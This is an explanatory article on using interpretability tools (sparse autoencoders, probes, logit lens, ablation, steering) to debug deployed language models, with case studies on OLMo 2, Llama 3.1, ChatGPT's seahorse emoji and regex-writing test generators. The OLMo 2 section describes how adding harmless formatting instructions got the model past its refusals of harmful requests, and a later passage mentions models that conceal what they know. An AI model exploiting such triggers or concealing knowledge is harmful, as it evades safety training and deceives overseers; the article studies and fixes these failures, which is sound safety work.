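# Using interpretability tools to debug the behaviour of deployed language models

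## What it means to debug a language model from the inside

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing which word is likely to come next. Companies have built chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service tools on such models, and when one of these products gives a wrong or unwanted answer, somebody has to find out why. In conventional software, a programmer can read the code that produced the error. A language model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and no engineer decides what any single weight is for.

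Engineers can learn a good deal about a language model from outside, by changing the prompt and comparing the answers. They can also examine the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, using methods from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how neural networks reach their outputs. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument for the extra effort, which is that two failures that look alike can have different internal causes. A model may give too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt or too much to an irrelevant part, or its internal representations may be biased. Rewording the prompt could fix one of these problems but not another.

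### From text to activations to the next token

Most current language models are transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, describes the transformer's computation as a series of additions. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

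Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that a pronoun can pick up the name it stands for. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the update for one layer is:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

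An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at a given layer for a given token. Each part of each layer only adds to the residual stream, the vector passed from layer to layer. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, and an engineer can estimate how much each part contributed to a particular word.

### What counts as a found failure

A deployed model is one that outside users or customers are using, as opposed to a training checkpoint or a model built for research. A found failure is one someone came across in use or in testing. Researchers often study planted failures instead, because they know the right answer in advance. However, fine-tuning a model narrowly on a flaw can leave strong traces in its activations, which make the flaw unrealistically easy to detect.

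Xiao and Aranguri (2026) raise this objection in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* and instead study a failure that nobody had planted. They examine a model from the OLMo 2 family, which the Allen Institute for AI released openly. The model refuses a harmful request made on its own, but sometimes complies when the user adds a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On one prompt of this kind, it complied about 7% of the time. The checkpoint from before preference training refused with or without the added instruction. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. Researchers found the failure, not users, although users add such instructions all the time.

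### Four jobs

Debugging consists of noticing a failure, locating what produces it, tracing it to its origin, and fixing it without causing new damage. A tool that does one of these jobs well may be no use for the others.

People often notice a problem without interpretability, when a user complains or a test turns up a bad answer. Internal tools help when a known problem is too frequent or too expensive to check by hand, since a classifier can monitor the activations of a running product. They also help when nobody knew what to test for. For example, Xiao and Aranguri took a sample of real user prompts and compared OLMo 2's answers from before and after its preference training. For each prompt, they fed both answers to the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. Grouping the results revealed some harmless changes, such as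 bold titles and longer replies to greetings, and a cluster of harmful requests that the model had begun to answer.

Locating a failure means finding the layer, component or direction in the activations that produces the bad output. Tan and colleagues looked for the first wrong token in an answer and a better alternative, then estimated how much each input token and internal state contributed to the model's preference for the wrong one. They accepted only pairs where substituting the alternative corrected the answer and the model had clearly preferred the wrong token. Between 17.0% and 40.7% of failures qualified, depending on the benchmark, and the method gave useful signals for only some of those. They tested open models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, using failures from benchmarks rather than from customers.

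The origin of a failure may lie in the prompt, in the training data, or in the reward, which is the score used during training to mark which answers were good. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) argues that a developer who knows which training examples lie behind a harmful or false answer can remove them. For OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri computed a direction for each of the 378,341 preference pairs by subtracting the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. They then ranked the pairs by how closely each direction matched the change in behaviour they were tracing. The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having another language model judge the pairs. *DebugLM* (2026) instead trains the model itself to name the dataset behind a behaviour, and to respond with a refusal when a developer has asked it to suppress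 that dataset. A developer has to build this in during training, so it isn't an option for most models already in use.

Knowledge of a model's internals has proved hardest to use for fixing its errors. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested four methods of correcting a model's errors in a safety-critical task. Classifiers trained on the model's activations identified the hazards almost perfectly, but the interventions corrected a minority of the errors at best. Correction has worked better in models that experts designed for it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a model that uses named medical concepts to make predictions about knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and its performance improved markedly when experts made corrections. But someone must choose and label those concepts beforehand, and they transfer poorly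 to other tasks.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation mean little by themselves, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, known as superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. In this account, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and only a few concepts are present at any one time.

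A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, which OpenAI calls a latent. The language model itself does not change. According to Zhang and colleagues, the set usually has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions.

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation x into a list a of feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the basic form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

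a = ReLU(xE + b)

x̂ = aD + c

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rows of D are the features. Training minimizes the loss L. The first term of L is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of their strengths to zero.

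A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take an activation of three numbers, x = (3.0, 1.3, 1.5), and an SAE with four features. Let the encoder multiply x by each feature's direction, add an offset, and apply ReLU:

| Feature | Direction | Product with x | Offset | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.98 | +0.02 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.3 | −1.6 | 0 |
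| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.5 | −1.6 | 0 |

Two features are active. With c set to zero, the decoder adds 3.0 × (1, 0, 0) to 2.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) and gets (3.0, 1.2, 1.6), which differs from the original by 0.1 in two coordinates. The reconstruction error is therefore 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The strengths add up to 5.0, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52.

Features 1, 3 and 4 could have reproduced the activation exactly, with strengths of 3.0, 1.3 and 1.5. The loss would then be 0.1 × 5.8 = 0.58, so the rewrite with two features has the lower loss despite its error. If the researcher lowers λ to 0.01, the loss is 0.07 with two features and 0.058 with three, so three features become the better choice. The features an SAE finds therefore depend partly on its settings. Shu and colleagues describe the same trade-off at full scale, where a high λ discards information and a low λ gives features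 that are harder to interpret.

The leftover error can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features replaced GPT-4's real activations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An SAE's features also depend on the text it was trained on. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. An engineer can therefore examine every active feature and still miss a cause that lies in the leftover error or for which the SAE never learned a feature. Researchers disagree about whether SAEs do better than simpler methods.

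### Labels are hypotheses

Training gives a feature a direction and an index, but no name. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common. They can also multiply the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to see which words it makes more likely. The two methods agree on a feature shown by Shu and colleagues, which is active on a passage about starch and cooking and has "food", "Foods" and "FOOD" among its top words.

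Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models write most of the labels. A person or another model then tests a label by using it to predict where the feature will be active. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, object that this process is circular and has no ground truth, so when a label is bad, it is hard to tell whether the feature has no clear meaning or the labelling model got it wrong. They propose bringing people back into the checking, and they tried this on 16,384 features.

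Sharkey and colleagues cite another reason for caution: in a study of BERT, an older language model, human annotators read very different meanings into the same directions depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Directions that researchers chose arbitrarily have also received plausible labels. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that automatic labelling scores can be high even on random structure.

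An even bigger difficulty for debugging is that a label based on the texts that activate a feature describes what triggers the feature, not what it does. A feature that is active on deceptive text may help the model recognise deception in messages it receives but play no part in producing deceptive text.

### Probes, the logit lens, ablation and steering

Engineers use a linear probe to look for a concept they have already chosen, such as whether a request is harmful. The engineer gathers examples labelled yes and no, runs them through the model, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups. Probes take little compute and are easy to compare across layers, but they find only what the engineer thought to look for. A high score shows that the information is present in the activations but doesn't establish that the model uses it. Because activations contain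 so many numbers, a probe can also rely on an accidental correlation, so Sharkey and colleagues want probes tested on data unlike the training examples.

The logit lens converts an intermediate activation into a list of likely words. A transformer normally applies the unembedding matrix only after the last layer. The logit lens also applies it at earlier layers, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Zhang and colleagues describe its use on multilingual models, whose middle layers favoured English-centred concepts before the last layers moved back to the target language.

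The logit lens is only an approximation. As *PatchLens* (2026) explains, later layers may overwrite a word that ranks highest at layer 10, and information that the model relies on may never appear near the top of the list. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically favours some words over others and works badly on several models, including BLOOM. The tuned lens adds a small trained correction for each layer. It decodes more accurately but shows less clearly at which layer the model had finished its computation. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses one language model to describe an activation in sentences and another to reconstruct the activation from that description.

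Unlike these tools, ablation changes something in the model. The engineer removes a component or direction, or sets it to an average value, and then lets the rest of the model run. In the toy case above, removing feature 2 means subtracting 2.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) from the activation, leaving (3.0, 0.1, −0.1) for the later layers. If the bad answer disappears, the feature had some part in it. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers zeroed the neurons that were active mainly on Chinese text, and the model switched to English.

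Ablation can give misleading results. Another part of the model may compensate for the missing component, making an important component appear unimportant. The altered activation may also be unlike any that occurred in training, and that alone may make the model behave oddly. Each ablation also requires a separate run of the model, so engineers with thousands of candidate components often begin with attribution. This method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output, and the engineers then ablate only the most promising ones. An attribution graph links these estimates into a diagram that runs from the input tokens through features to the output.

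Steering uses the same kind of change to control the model. The engineer adds a direction v to the activation x while the model runs, giving x + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α subtracts the direction. The direction may be an SAE feature, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones. Steering takes little compute, and the engineer can switch it off. It can also change behaviour the engineer didn't mean to change, because few directions correspond to exactly one concept.

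### Grades of evidence for a diagnosis

An engineer can have four kinds of evidence that a feature causes a failure. From weakest to strongest, they are that the feature is active when the failure occurs, that removing the feature changes the behaviour, that the diagnosis predicts new failures, and that correcting the supposed cause removes the failure.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show how little an engineer can conclude from activations alone. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, the engineer can conclude that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer computes the refusal, because an earlier concept might drive both the activations and the refusal.

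Removing a feature or steering with it gives stronger evidence, because the engineer has changed something and watched the result. But that evidence covers only the prompts tested. Other pathways in the model may produce the same failure, and rephrasing the request may bypass the intervention. Researchers often claim more than this. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

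A diagnosis can predict new failures, while a story made up after the fact cannot, and Sharkey and colleagues list such predictions among the ways to validate an explanation. The OLMo 2 behaviour allows a simple test: if formatting instructions set off the harmful answers, other harmless instructions should too. Xiao and Aranguri found that "use only exclamation marks" and "respond in formal English" had a similar effect. This supports their account of the trigger, but it is not yet evidence about the behaviour's origin in the training data.

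To test the supposed cause of the harmful answers, they corrected the preference data and retrained from the checkpoint before preference training. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%. Keeping those pairs but swapping the accepted and rejected answers reduced it by 78%, to 1.7%. Selecting the pairs by gradients or with a judging model reduced it less.

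Removing the 30,000 pairs had a smaller effect than swapping their answers, but it is a cleaner test of whether the pairs caused the harmful answers. Swapping teaches the model to refuse, which might reduce harmful answers whatever their cause. Some harmful answers remained in both cases, so the pairs were probably not the only cause. Xiao and Aranguri also tested the retrained models on mathematics, instruction following and needless refusal to check whether the fix had caused new damage. These experiments used research copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and did not change the version released to users.

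### Who can use these tools

Access decides much of what an engineer can do, and the requirements differ from tool to tool.

| Tool | Main job | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tests | Noticing; tracing a failure to the prompt | Inputs and outputs |
| Linear probe | Noticing | Activations and labelled examples |
| SAE features | Locating | Activations, and an SAE trained on that model |
| Logit lens | Locating | Activations and the unembedding matrix |
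| Attribution | Locating | Activations, weights and gradients |
| Ablation | Locating | Permission to change activations during a run |
| Steering | Fixing | Permission to change activations during a run |
| Training-data attribution | Tracing | Training data, checkpoints and activations |
| Retraining | Fixing | Weights, training data and training code |

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, record its activations and alter them, but large models and long transcripts make this harder. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer they want to study, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Tan and colleagues mention a popular analysis package that handles 2,048 tokens by default for the Qwen3 models they studied, while the agent tasks in their sample averaged 12,374 tokens.

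Tracing a failure to training data requires more than the model's weights. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo 2 because retraining requires the post-training data, the training software and the intermediate checkpoints, and they know of no other recent, competitive open models whose developers release all three. For most open-weight models, an outsider who locates a failure therefore cannot confirm where it came from.

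Customers of a closed model can normally only send and receive text. They cannot see or change the model's activations, so their only tool is testing prompts. Unless the developer grants special access, only its own staff can look inside the model when it fails.

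## Llama 3.1 and the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8

Meta's Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so people outside the company could examine its internals when it made an error that users had already noticed in chatbots. When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, the 8-billion-parameter chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered 9.11. In October 2024, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, used this error to demonstrate Monitor, an interface that shows which of a model's neurons matter on a prompt and lets the user suppress them. The model was deployed, and nobody had planted the error. The repair applied only within Monitor and did not change the model that Meta distributes.

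### From the wrong answer to groups of neurons

Monitor works with the model's own neurons, not with SAE features. A neuron in Llama belongs to the feed-forward part of a layer. It computes one number for each token:

a = SiLU(w · z) × (v · z)

Here z is the token's residual stream vector as it enters the feed-forward part, and w and v are lists of learned weights. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron multiplies its own fixed direction by a and adds the result to the residual stream. Setting a to zero removes that contribution. The model has 14,336 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all.

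Transluce labelled every neuron so that a list of active neurons would be readable. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The researchers ran chat conversations and web pages through Llama and kept the excerpts on which each neuron was most active. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini generated 25 candidate descriptions from those excerpts. A second fine-tuned model, the simulator, then used each description to predict the neuron's activation, token by token, on text that hadn't been used to write the description. The description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations became the label. Each neuron has two labels, one for positive activations and one for negative.

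The labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. Labelling the whole model costs roughly $21,000, at about $0.046 per neuron.

The scoring step rules out some plausible but wrong descriptions. For one neuron in the last layer, a description based on mentions of stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one based on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron was apparently responding to spelling, but a reader who saw only the word "stable" among the examples could easily have concluded that it responded to the idea of stability.

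Monitor can group the neurons that matter for an answer by what their labels have in common. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the groups included Bible verses and dates, which suggest that the model may treat the numbers as one or the other. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 9/11 comes after 9/8 in American dates, so in either case the model would compare 11 with 8 and wrongly pick 9.11. When Transluce suppressed the neurons in these groups, Llama answered that 9.8 is larger.

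### What the labels leave open

This explanation depends on the word "Bible" in the labels, which describe what a neuron does when it is most active. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behaviour sometimes depends on neurons at lower levels of activity, where the label may not describe the text. For example, a neuron might respond to any pair of numbers separated by a punctuation mark, but respond most strongly to Bible references because they contain many such pairs. Its label would then mention Bible verses, and suppressing it might well change how the model compares decimals even if the error had nothing to do with the Bible.

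Software versions are another candidate, since version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.8. So are numbered sections in a document. All these explanations fit the original question equally well, and choosing between them takes other pairs of numbers:

| Pair | Larger number | Possible verses? | Possible month and day? | What the pair would help to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | Yes | Yes | Nothing further; every explanation fits |
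| 41.8 and 41.11 | 41.8 | Yes | No | Whether dates are needed for the error |
| 9.8 and 9.75 | 9.8 | No | No | Whether the error is more general than verses and dates |
| 9.8 and 9.85 | 9.85 | No | No | Whether suppression merely favours the shorter number |

An engineer would ask the model these questions before and after suppressing the neurons. If Llama also compares 9.8 and 9.75 incorrectly, and suppressing the "Bible" neurons corrects that too, the neurons probably do something broader than their labels suggest. If the suppression makes Llama call 9.8 larger than 9.85, it has only replaced one bias with another.

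The engineer should also suppress equally large groups of unrelated neurons in the same layers. Transluce says that its demonstration lacks detailed ablations and controls, so the Bible and date explanation remains a hypothesis supported by one intervention. A different decomposition of the model would provide another check. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists an SAE feature for "references to biblical texts and verses" in layer 21 of Llama-3.1-8B. That SAE is for the base model, before chat training, so a researcher would first have to confirm that the feature works the same way in the chat version.

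### The two r's in "berry"

A Monitor user who had been trying for some time to debug letter-counting errors with SAEs reported a similar repair in a comment on Transluce's launch announcement. Asked "How many rs are in berry?", Llama answered zero. Monitor showed groups of neurons labelled with currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed these neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

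The explanation is plausible and easy to test without access to the model's internals. Asking how many times the letter r appears in "berry" avoids the abbreviation, so if Llama still answers zero, rupees are unlikely to be the main problem. Asking about the t's in "butter" would show whether the model makes the same error when no currency is involved. The engineer could also suppress the neurons and ask how many r's are in "banana". An answer of two would show that the intervention had only made "two" more likely.

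One repaired answer is weak evidence because the model may have been close to giving the right answer anyway. If the score for 9.11 is 0.2 higher than the score for 9.8, the softmax function gives them probabilities of about 55% and 45%, leaving other tokens aside. Any disturbance that raises the score for 9.8 by more than 0.2 relative to the score for 9.11 will then reverse the preferred answer, whatever the disturbed neurons represent.

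An interface that makes it easy to suppress neurons also makes it easy to try many groups of them. If suppressing each irrelevant group had an independent one-in-five chance of flipping the answer, a user who tried five groups would have a 67% chance of at least one success. The user would naturally report the group that worked, along with whatever explanation its label suggests.

### A neuron repair with controls

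In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have since carried out these checks on another failure. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models can get stuck repeating themselves when listing facts. One of them, asked for the 88 constellations, gave 47 mostly correct entries and then Volans for all the rest. To find candidate neurons, the researchers multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the repeated token's log-probability with respect to that activation. They then permanently edited the weights of the best candidates and generated full answers to test the effect.

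They chose the edits on one set of prompts and tested them on another, with different random seeds. Loops fell from 46 of 384 answers to 12. Most of the improvement came from two of the four models, and four of the six test prompts were paraphrases of ones used earlier, so the result is weaker evidence for how the edits would work on entirely new requests.

For each model, the researchers also made five random edits of the same kind and size in the same layers. In some settings, editing the chosen neurons clearly worked better. For the 26-billion-parameter model, and for the smallest model when it reasoned before answering, they could not distinguish the effect of the chosen edit from that of the random ones. Without the random edits, all four repairs would have looked like evidence that they had found the responsible components.

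The neuron rankings were also unstable. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the attribution on different looping answers to the same prompt, the rankings had an average correlation of just 0.056 in one model and 0.122 in another. In the smallest model, ablation pointed to layers 13 to 15, but the edits that worked best were in layers 10 and 12. The researchers therefore use attribution to generate candidates and judge the edits by the complete answers. The same caution applies to a list of neurons that Monitor shows for a single answer.

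Lazaridis and colleagues compared their weight edits with a simpler remedy, a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. In one model, a strong penalty ruined 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task, because code needs repeated tokens. The weight edits caused no statistically detectable loss on general benchmarks. Lazaridis and colleagues published the edited Gemma models separately from Google's releases. For 9.8 and 9.11, the corresponding baseline would be an instruction to treat the numbers as decimals.

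Transluce released the code for Monitor and its neuron descriptions, so other researchers can run similar tests on Llama. In the summer of 2026, Transluce's GitHub page still featured a toolkit for describing a model's features and using them to steer it. Transluce was also maintaining Docent, a tool for analysing transcripts of AI agents.

### The seahorse emoji

In 2025 users found that when they asked ChatGPT for a seahorse emoji, it would announce the emoji, print a different one, correct itself and try again. Unicode, the standard that determines which emoji phones and computers can exchange, has no seahorse. However, Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* describes one among the built-in characters of a 1988 Toshiba word processor.

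Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, examined the failure with the logit lens in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). In Vogel's account, the model combines "seahorse" and "emoji" in its residual stream, much as it would for an emoji that exists. According to *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, which credits the explanation to Brian Huang, the model fails at the last step because the unembedding matrix has no output that matches the combination.

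In a simplified example, the final vector has three dimensions, for sea creatures, horses and emoji, and equals (1, 1, 1). A seahorse emoji with the direction (1, 1, 1) would score 3, but the vocabulary doesn't contain one. A fish emoji at (1, 0, 1) and a horse emoji at (0, 1, 1) each score 2, and a dog emoji at (0, 0, 1) scores 1. The model therefore prints a fish or a horse. It then reads that emoji as part of its input, where the mismatch with the request is visible, and starts to correct itself. Real models often build an emoji from several tokens, so the actual calculation takes more than one step.

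This explains why the model outputs the wrong emoji, but not why it responds as if a seahorse emoji existed. Vogel, quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models may have picked up this belief from the many people who share it, or may have generalised from the other sea animals in Unicode. The logit lens cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations, since both concern the training data.

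ChatGPT was a deployed product with closed weights, so the logit lens evidence must come from an open-weights model. Applying that evidence to ChatGPT assumes that the two behave alike, but they may fail for different reasons. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reported that Gemini and Meta AI answered that no such emoji exists, and that both referred to the blog post about the phenomenon. A chatbot that finds the post on the web can give the right answer even if its internal representations have not changed.

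Comparing failures with successful cases would strengthen the diagnosis. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for AI agents that operate websites and sometimes try to use a button or search box that isn't on the page. At the point where the agent names the element, the logit lens shows layers 21 to 27 settling on generic labels such as "Search" or "Explore" in failed attempts, and on the correct element in successful ones. The equivalent test for the seahorse would be to request a dolphin, which has an emoji, and several other animals that don't. If the account is right, the same build-up should appear in every case, followed by the correct emoji where one exists and a near neighbour where none does.

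Researchers could also repeat the reading with the tuned lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that the features that most influence that lens also influence the model's own output. A more direct test would subtract the "horse" part of the vector just before the last layers and let the model continue. If the explanation is right, the model should produce fewer horse emoji and more fish emoji.

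## A test generator that kept using regular expressions

In 2024 a company called Benchify was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to find any that make it misbehave. The model often wrote these tests with regular expressions, or regexes, which made the tests unreliable. A regex is a compact formula for a pattern of text, such as "some letters, then an @ sign, then more letters".

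Benchify had noticed that the model was much more likely to write a test without false alarms when it used ordinary string operations, such as checking whether one piece of text contains another. These tests could be less thorough, but a regular expression (regex) is easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose a test checks a function that tidies up email addresses, and its regex allows only letters before the @ sign. If the function correctly returns an address with a digit there, the test reports a bug that doesn't exist. A test that only checks for an @ sign would avoid this false alarm but miss some real bugs.

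Benchify tried changing its prompt to tell the model not to use regexes, but the prompt was already long and complicated, and the model started breaking other instructions. The company also tried asking a second model to rewrite the answers. It abandoned both approaches.

In December 2024, Adam Karvonen, Dhruv Pai, Mason Wang and Ben Keigwin published *Sieve*, a case study from the AI company Tilde Research in which they used SAE features to suppress the regexes. Karvonen worked with Tilde on the project. The problem came from a commercial product, but the repair never went into that product. The case study's subtitle is *SAEs Beat Baselines on a Real-World Task*, so its value depends a good deal on which baselines the SAEs beat.

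### Steering only when the feature fires

The researchers worked with two small open-weight chat models: a 2-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also the model in the 9.11 case. For Gemma they used an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. It reads the residual stream at layer 8 and has about 16,000 features, with an average of 71 active per token. Like the Neuronpedia feature for Bible verses, it comes from the base model, before chat training.

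Tilde Research trained its own SAEs for Llama on a billion tokens of Python code and coding questions. These SAEs, which are in *sieve_coding*, cover layers 8, 10 and 12. They are TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest features for each token and set the others to zero, instead of penalising the total strength of the features. Here k is 64 or 512. Training took about nine hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, which is little for a tool of this kind. Because the training data is narrow, Tilde Research advises against using these SAEs for general purposes.

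To find a regex feature, an engineer can look for one that is active on code with regexes but not on similar code without them. The Sieve software includes a script that measures how well different directions work as classifiers. These include the SAE's encoder directions, linear probes, and contrastive vectors (differences between the average activations on two sets of examples).

The intervention removes the part of the activation that lies along the feature's direction, but only where the feature fires. Let x be the activation for a token, f(x) the strength of the regex feature, and d the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. In simplified form, the rule is:

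x′ = x − s(x · d)d, if f(x) > 0

x′ = x, otherwise

The product x · d measures how far the activation points in the feature's direction, and s sets how much of that component to remove. At s = 1 the rule removes all of it.

The toy SAE from the first section shows what the condition does. Feature 2 fired on the activation (3.0, 1.3, 1.5), so if it were the regex feature, the rule would have almost the same effect as the ablation described there. If feature 3, with the direction (0, 1, 0), were the regex feature instead, the rule would change nothing, because the feature's product with the activation is 1.3 and its offset of −1.6 keeps it from firing. Without the condition, an engineer would subtract the 1.3 anyway and get (3.0, 0, 1.5), damaging the part of the activation that the SAE had assigned to feature 2, which has nothing to do with regexes.

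*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes clamping, another common way to steer with an SAE. The engineer sets a feature to a chosen strength, decodes all the features, and passes the reconstruction, including the SAE's errors, to the rest of the model. In the toy case, clamping a feature that was already at zero would still replace (3.0, 1.3, 1.5) with the SAE's approximation, (3.0, 1.2, 1.6). The Sieve code computes only the chosen features and shifts the activation along their directions, so whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in place. This approach also takes less computation than running the full autoencoder.

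Conditional steering works only as well as the feature detects regexes. The model will write any regex the feature misses, and the intervention will disturb harmless code whenever the feature fires on it. Even a fairly accurate detector can produce many false positives, because most tokens in a test have nothing to do with regexes. Suppose that 100 tokens in every 100,000 belong to a regex, and that the feature fires on 90% of those and on 1% of the rest. It will fire correctly 90 times and wrongly 999 times, so more than 90% of interventions will affect harmless code.

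### What the SAEs had to beat

Karvonen and his co-authors compared conditional steering with constant SAE steering, which applies the feature's direction whether or not the feature fires, and with contrastive vectors and linear probes. They tested two versions of the condition, one applied to each token separately and one to the whole input. They ran each method at several strengths, because stronger steering removes more regexes but also does more damage to the rest of the output. They measured regex use, had a language model assess the generated code, and checked for broader damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge.

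Tilde Research reports that the SAE methods achieved Pareto dominance, meaning that for any setting of a baseline, some setting of an SAE method does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. If, to use invented numbers, steering with a probe left regexes in 10% of tests and kept 80% of tests usable, some SAE setting would have to match both figures and improve on at least one. This is a stronger result than a win at a single steering strength, which the researchers could have picked because it favoured their method.

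The standard setup uses 200 generations per method, which is too few to reliably detect small differences between methods. If 10 out of 200 tests contain a regex, the measured rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%, so a gap of two or three percentage points between methods could easily be chance. Trying many strengths makes this worse, because the strength that scores best does so partly by luck. Testing the chosen settings on fresh prompts, as Lazaridis and colleagues did with their neuron edits, would strengthen the regex result.

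A conditional SAE intervention differs from a constant contrastive vector both in its direction and in being off most of the time. Testing constant SAE steering helps to separate the effects of these two differences. If it does no better than the contrastive vector, while the conditional version does much better, most of the benefit comes from the condition. An engineer might then get the same benefit by using a good probe to switch steering on and off.

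### Two explanations, and doubts about both

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, wrote that if the account was right, this was the first known use of SAEs on a problem someone had run into in practice. He offered two explanations for why the SAEs did better than the alternatives, but was sceptical about how far either would apply to other problems.

One reason to use an SAE instead of a probe was that good labelled data is hard to get. A probe needs examples that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. Code with regexes tends to do more text processing than code without them, so a probe may learn a direction that mixes the two. Steering against that direction would interfere with the string operations that Benchify wanted the model to use. An SAE learns its features without labels, and the engineer needs far fewer examples to recognise the right feature than to train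 a probe.

Marks had argued before that interpretability would be most useful where something structural prevents people from collecting labelled data. An extreme case would be a model that conceals what it knows, because people couldn't reliably tell which answers to label as concealment. Labelled data for regexes is easy to get, because a short program can find them and a language model can write any number of examples with and without them. Marks thought that somebody skilled at generating synthetic data could probably train probes that outperformed the SAE features, and he put the chance that the researchers had just been unlucky with their probes at about 30%. He still saw some value in a method that spares the engineer this work.

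Later research on detection supports his caution. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE-based probes under difficult conditions such as scarce data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the probes had no consistent advantage over baselines in these conditions. Marks has also argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones.

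His other explanation was that steering with the SAE feature had few side effects. This surprised him more. A prompt can specify in plain words exactly what to avoid, so he expected it to be more precise than steering, but Benchify's prompt was apparently too long and complicated for such precision.

A reply to Marks gave the condition as the likely reason. An instruction in the prompt is present on every input, while conditional steering acts only when the feature fires. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered a small Gemma model unconditionally with an SAE feature for French and measured how well it predicted a random sample of texts. Its predictions improved most on a French page about grammar and worsened most on a Dutch story about football. Conditional steering would have left the predictions on the Dutch text unchanged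 as long as the feature didn't fire on it.

Marks expected the instruction problem to disappear as models grew, because larger models follow detailed instructions better. Anyone can check this by giving the same prompt to a newer model and counting the regexes, and the published code lets users change both the prompt and the model. If the newer model follows every instruction, Benchify's problem no longer needs steering. Marks wondered whether resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, might be a similar problem that making models larger would not solve on its own.

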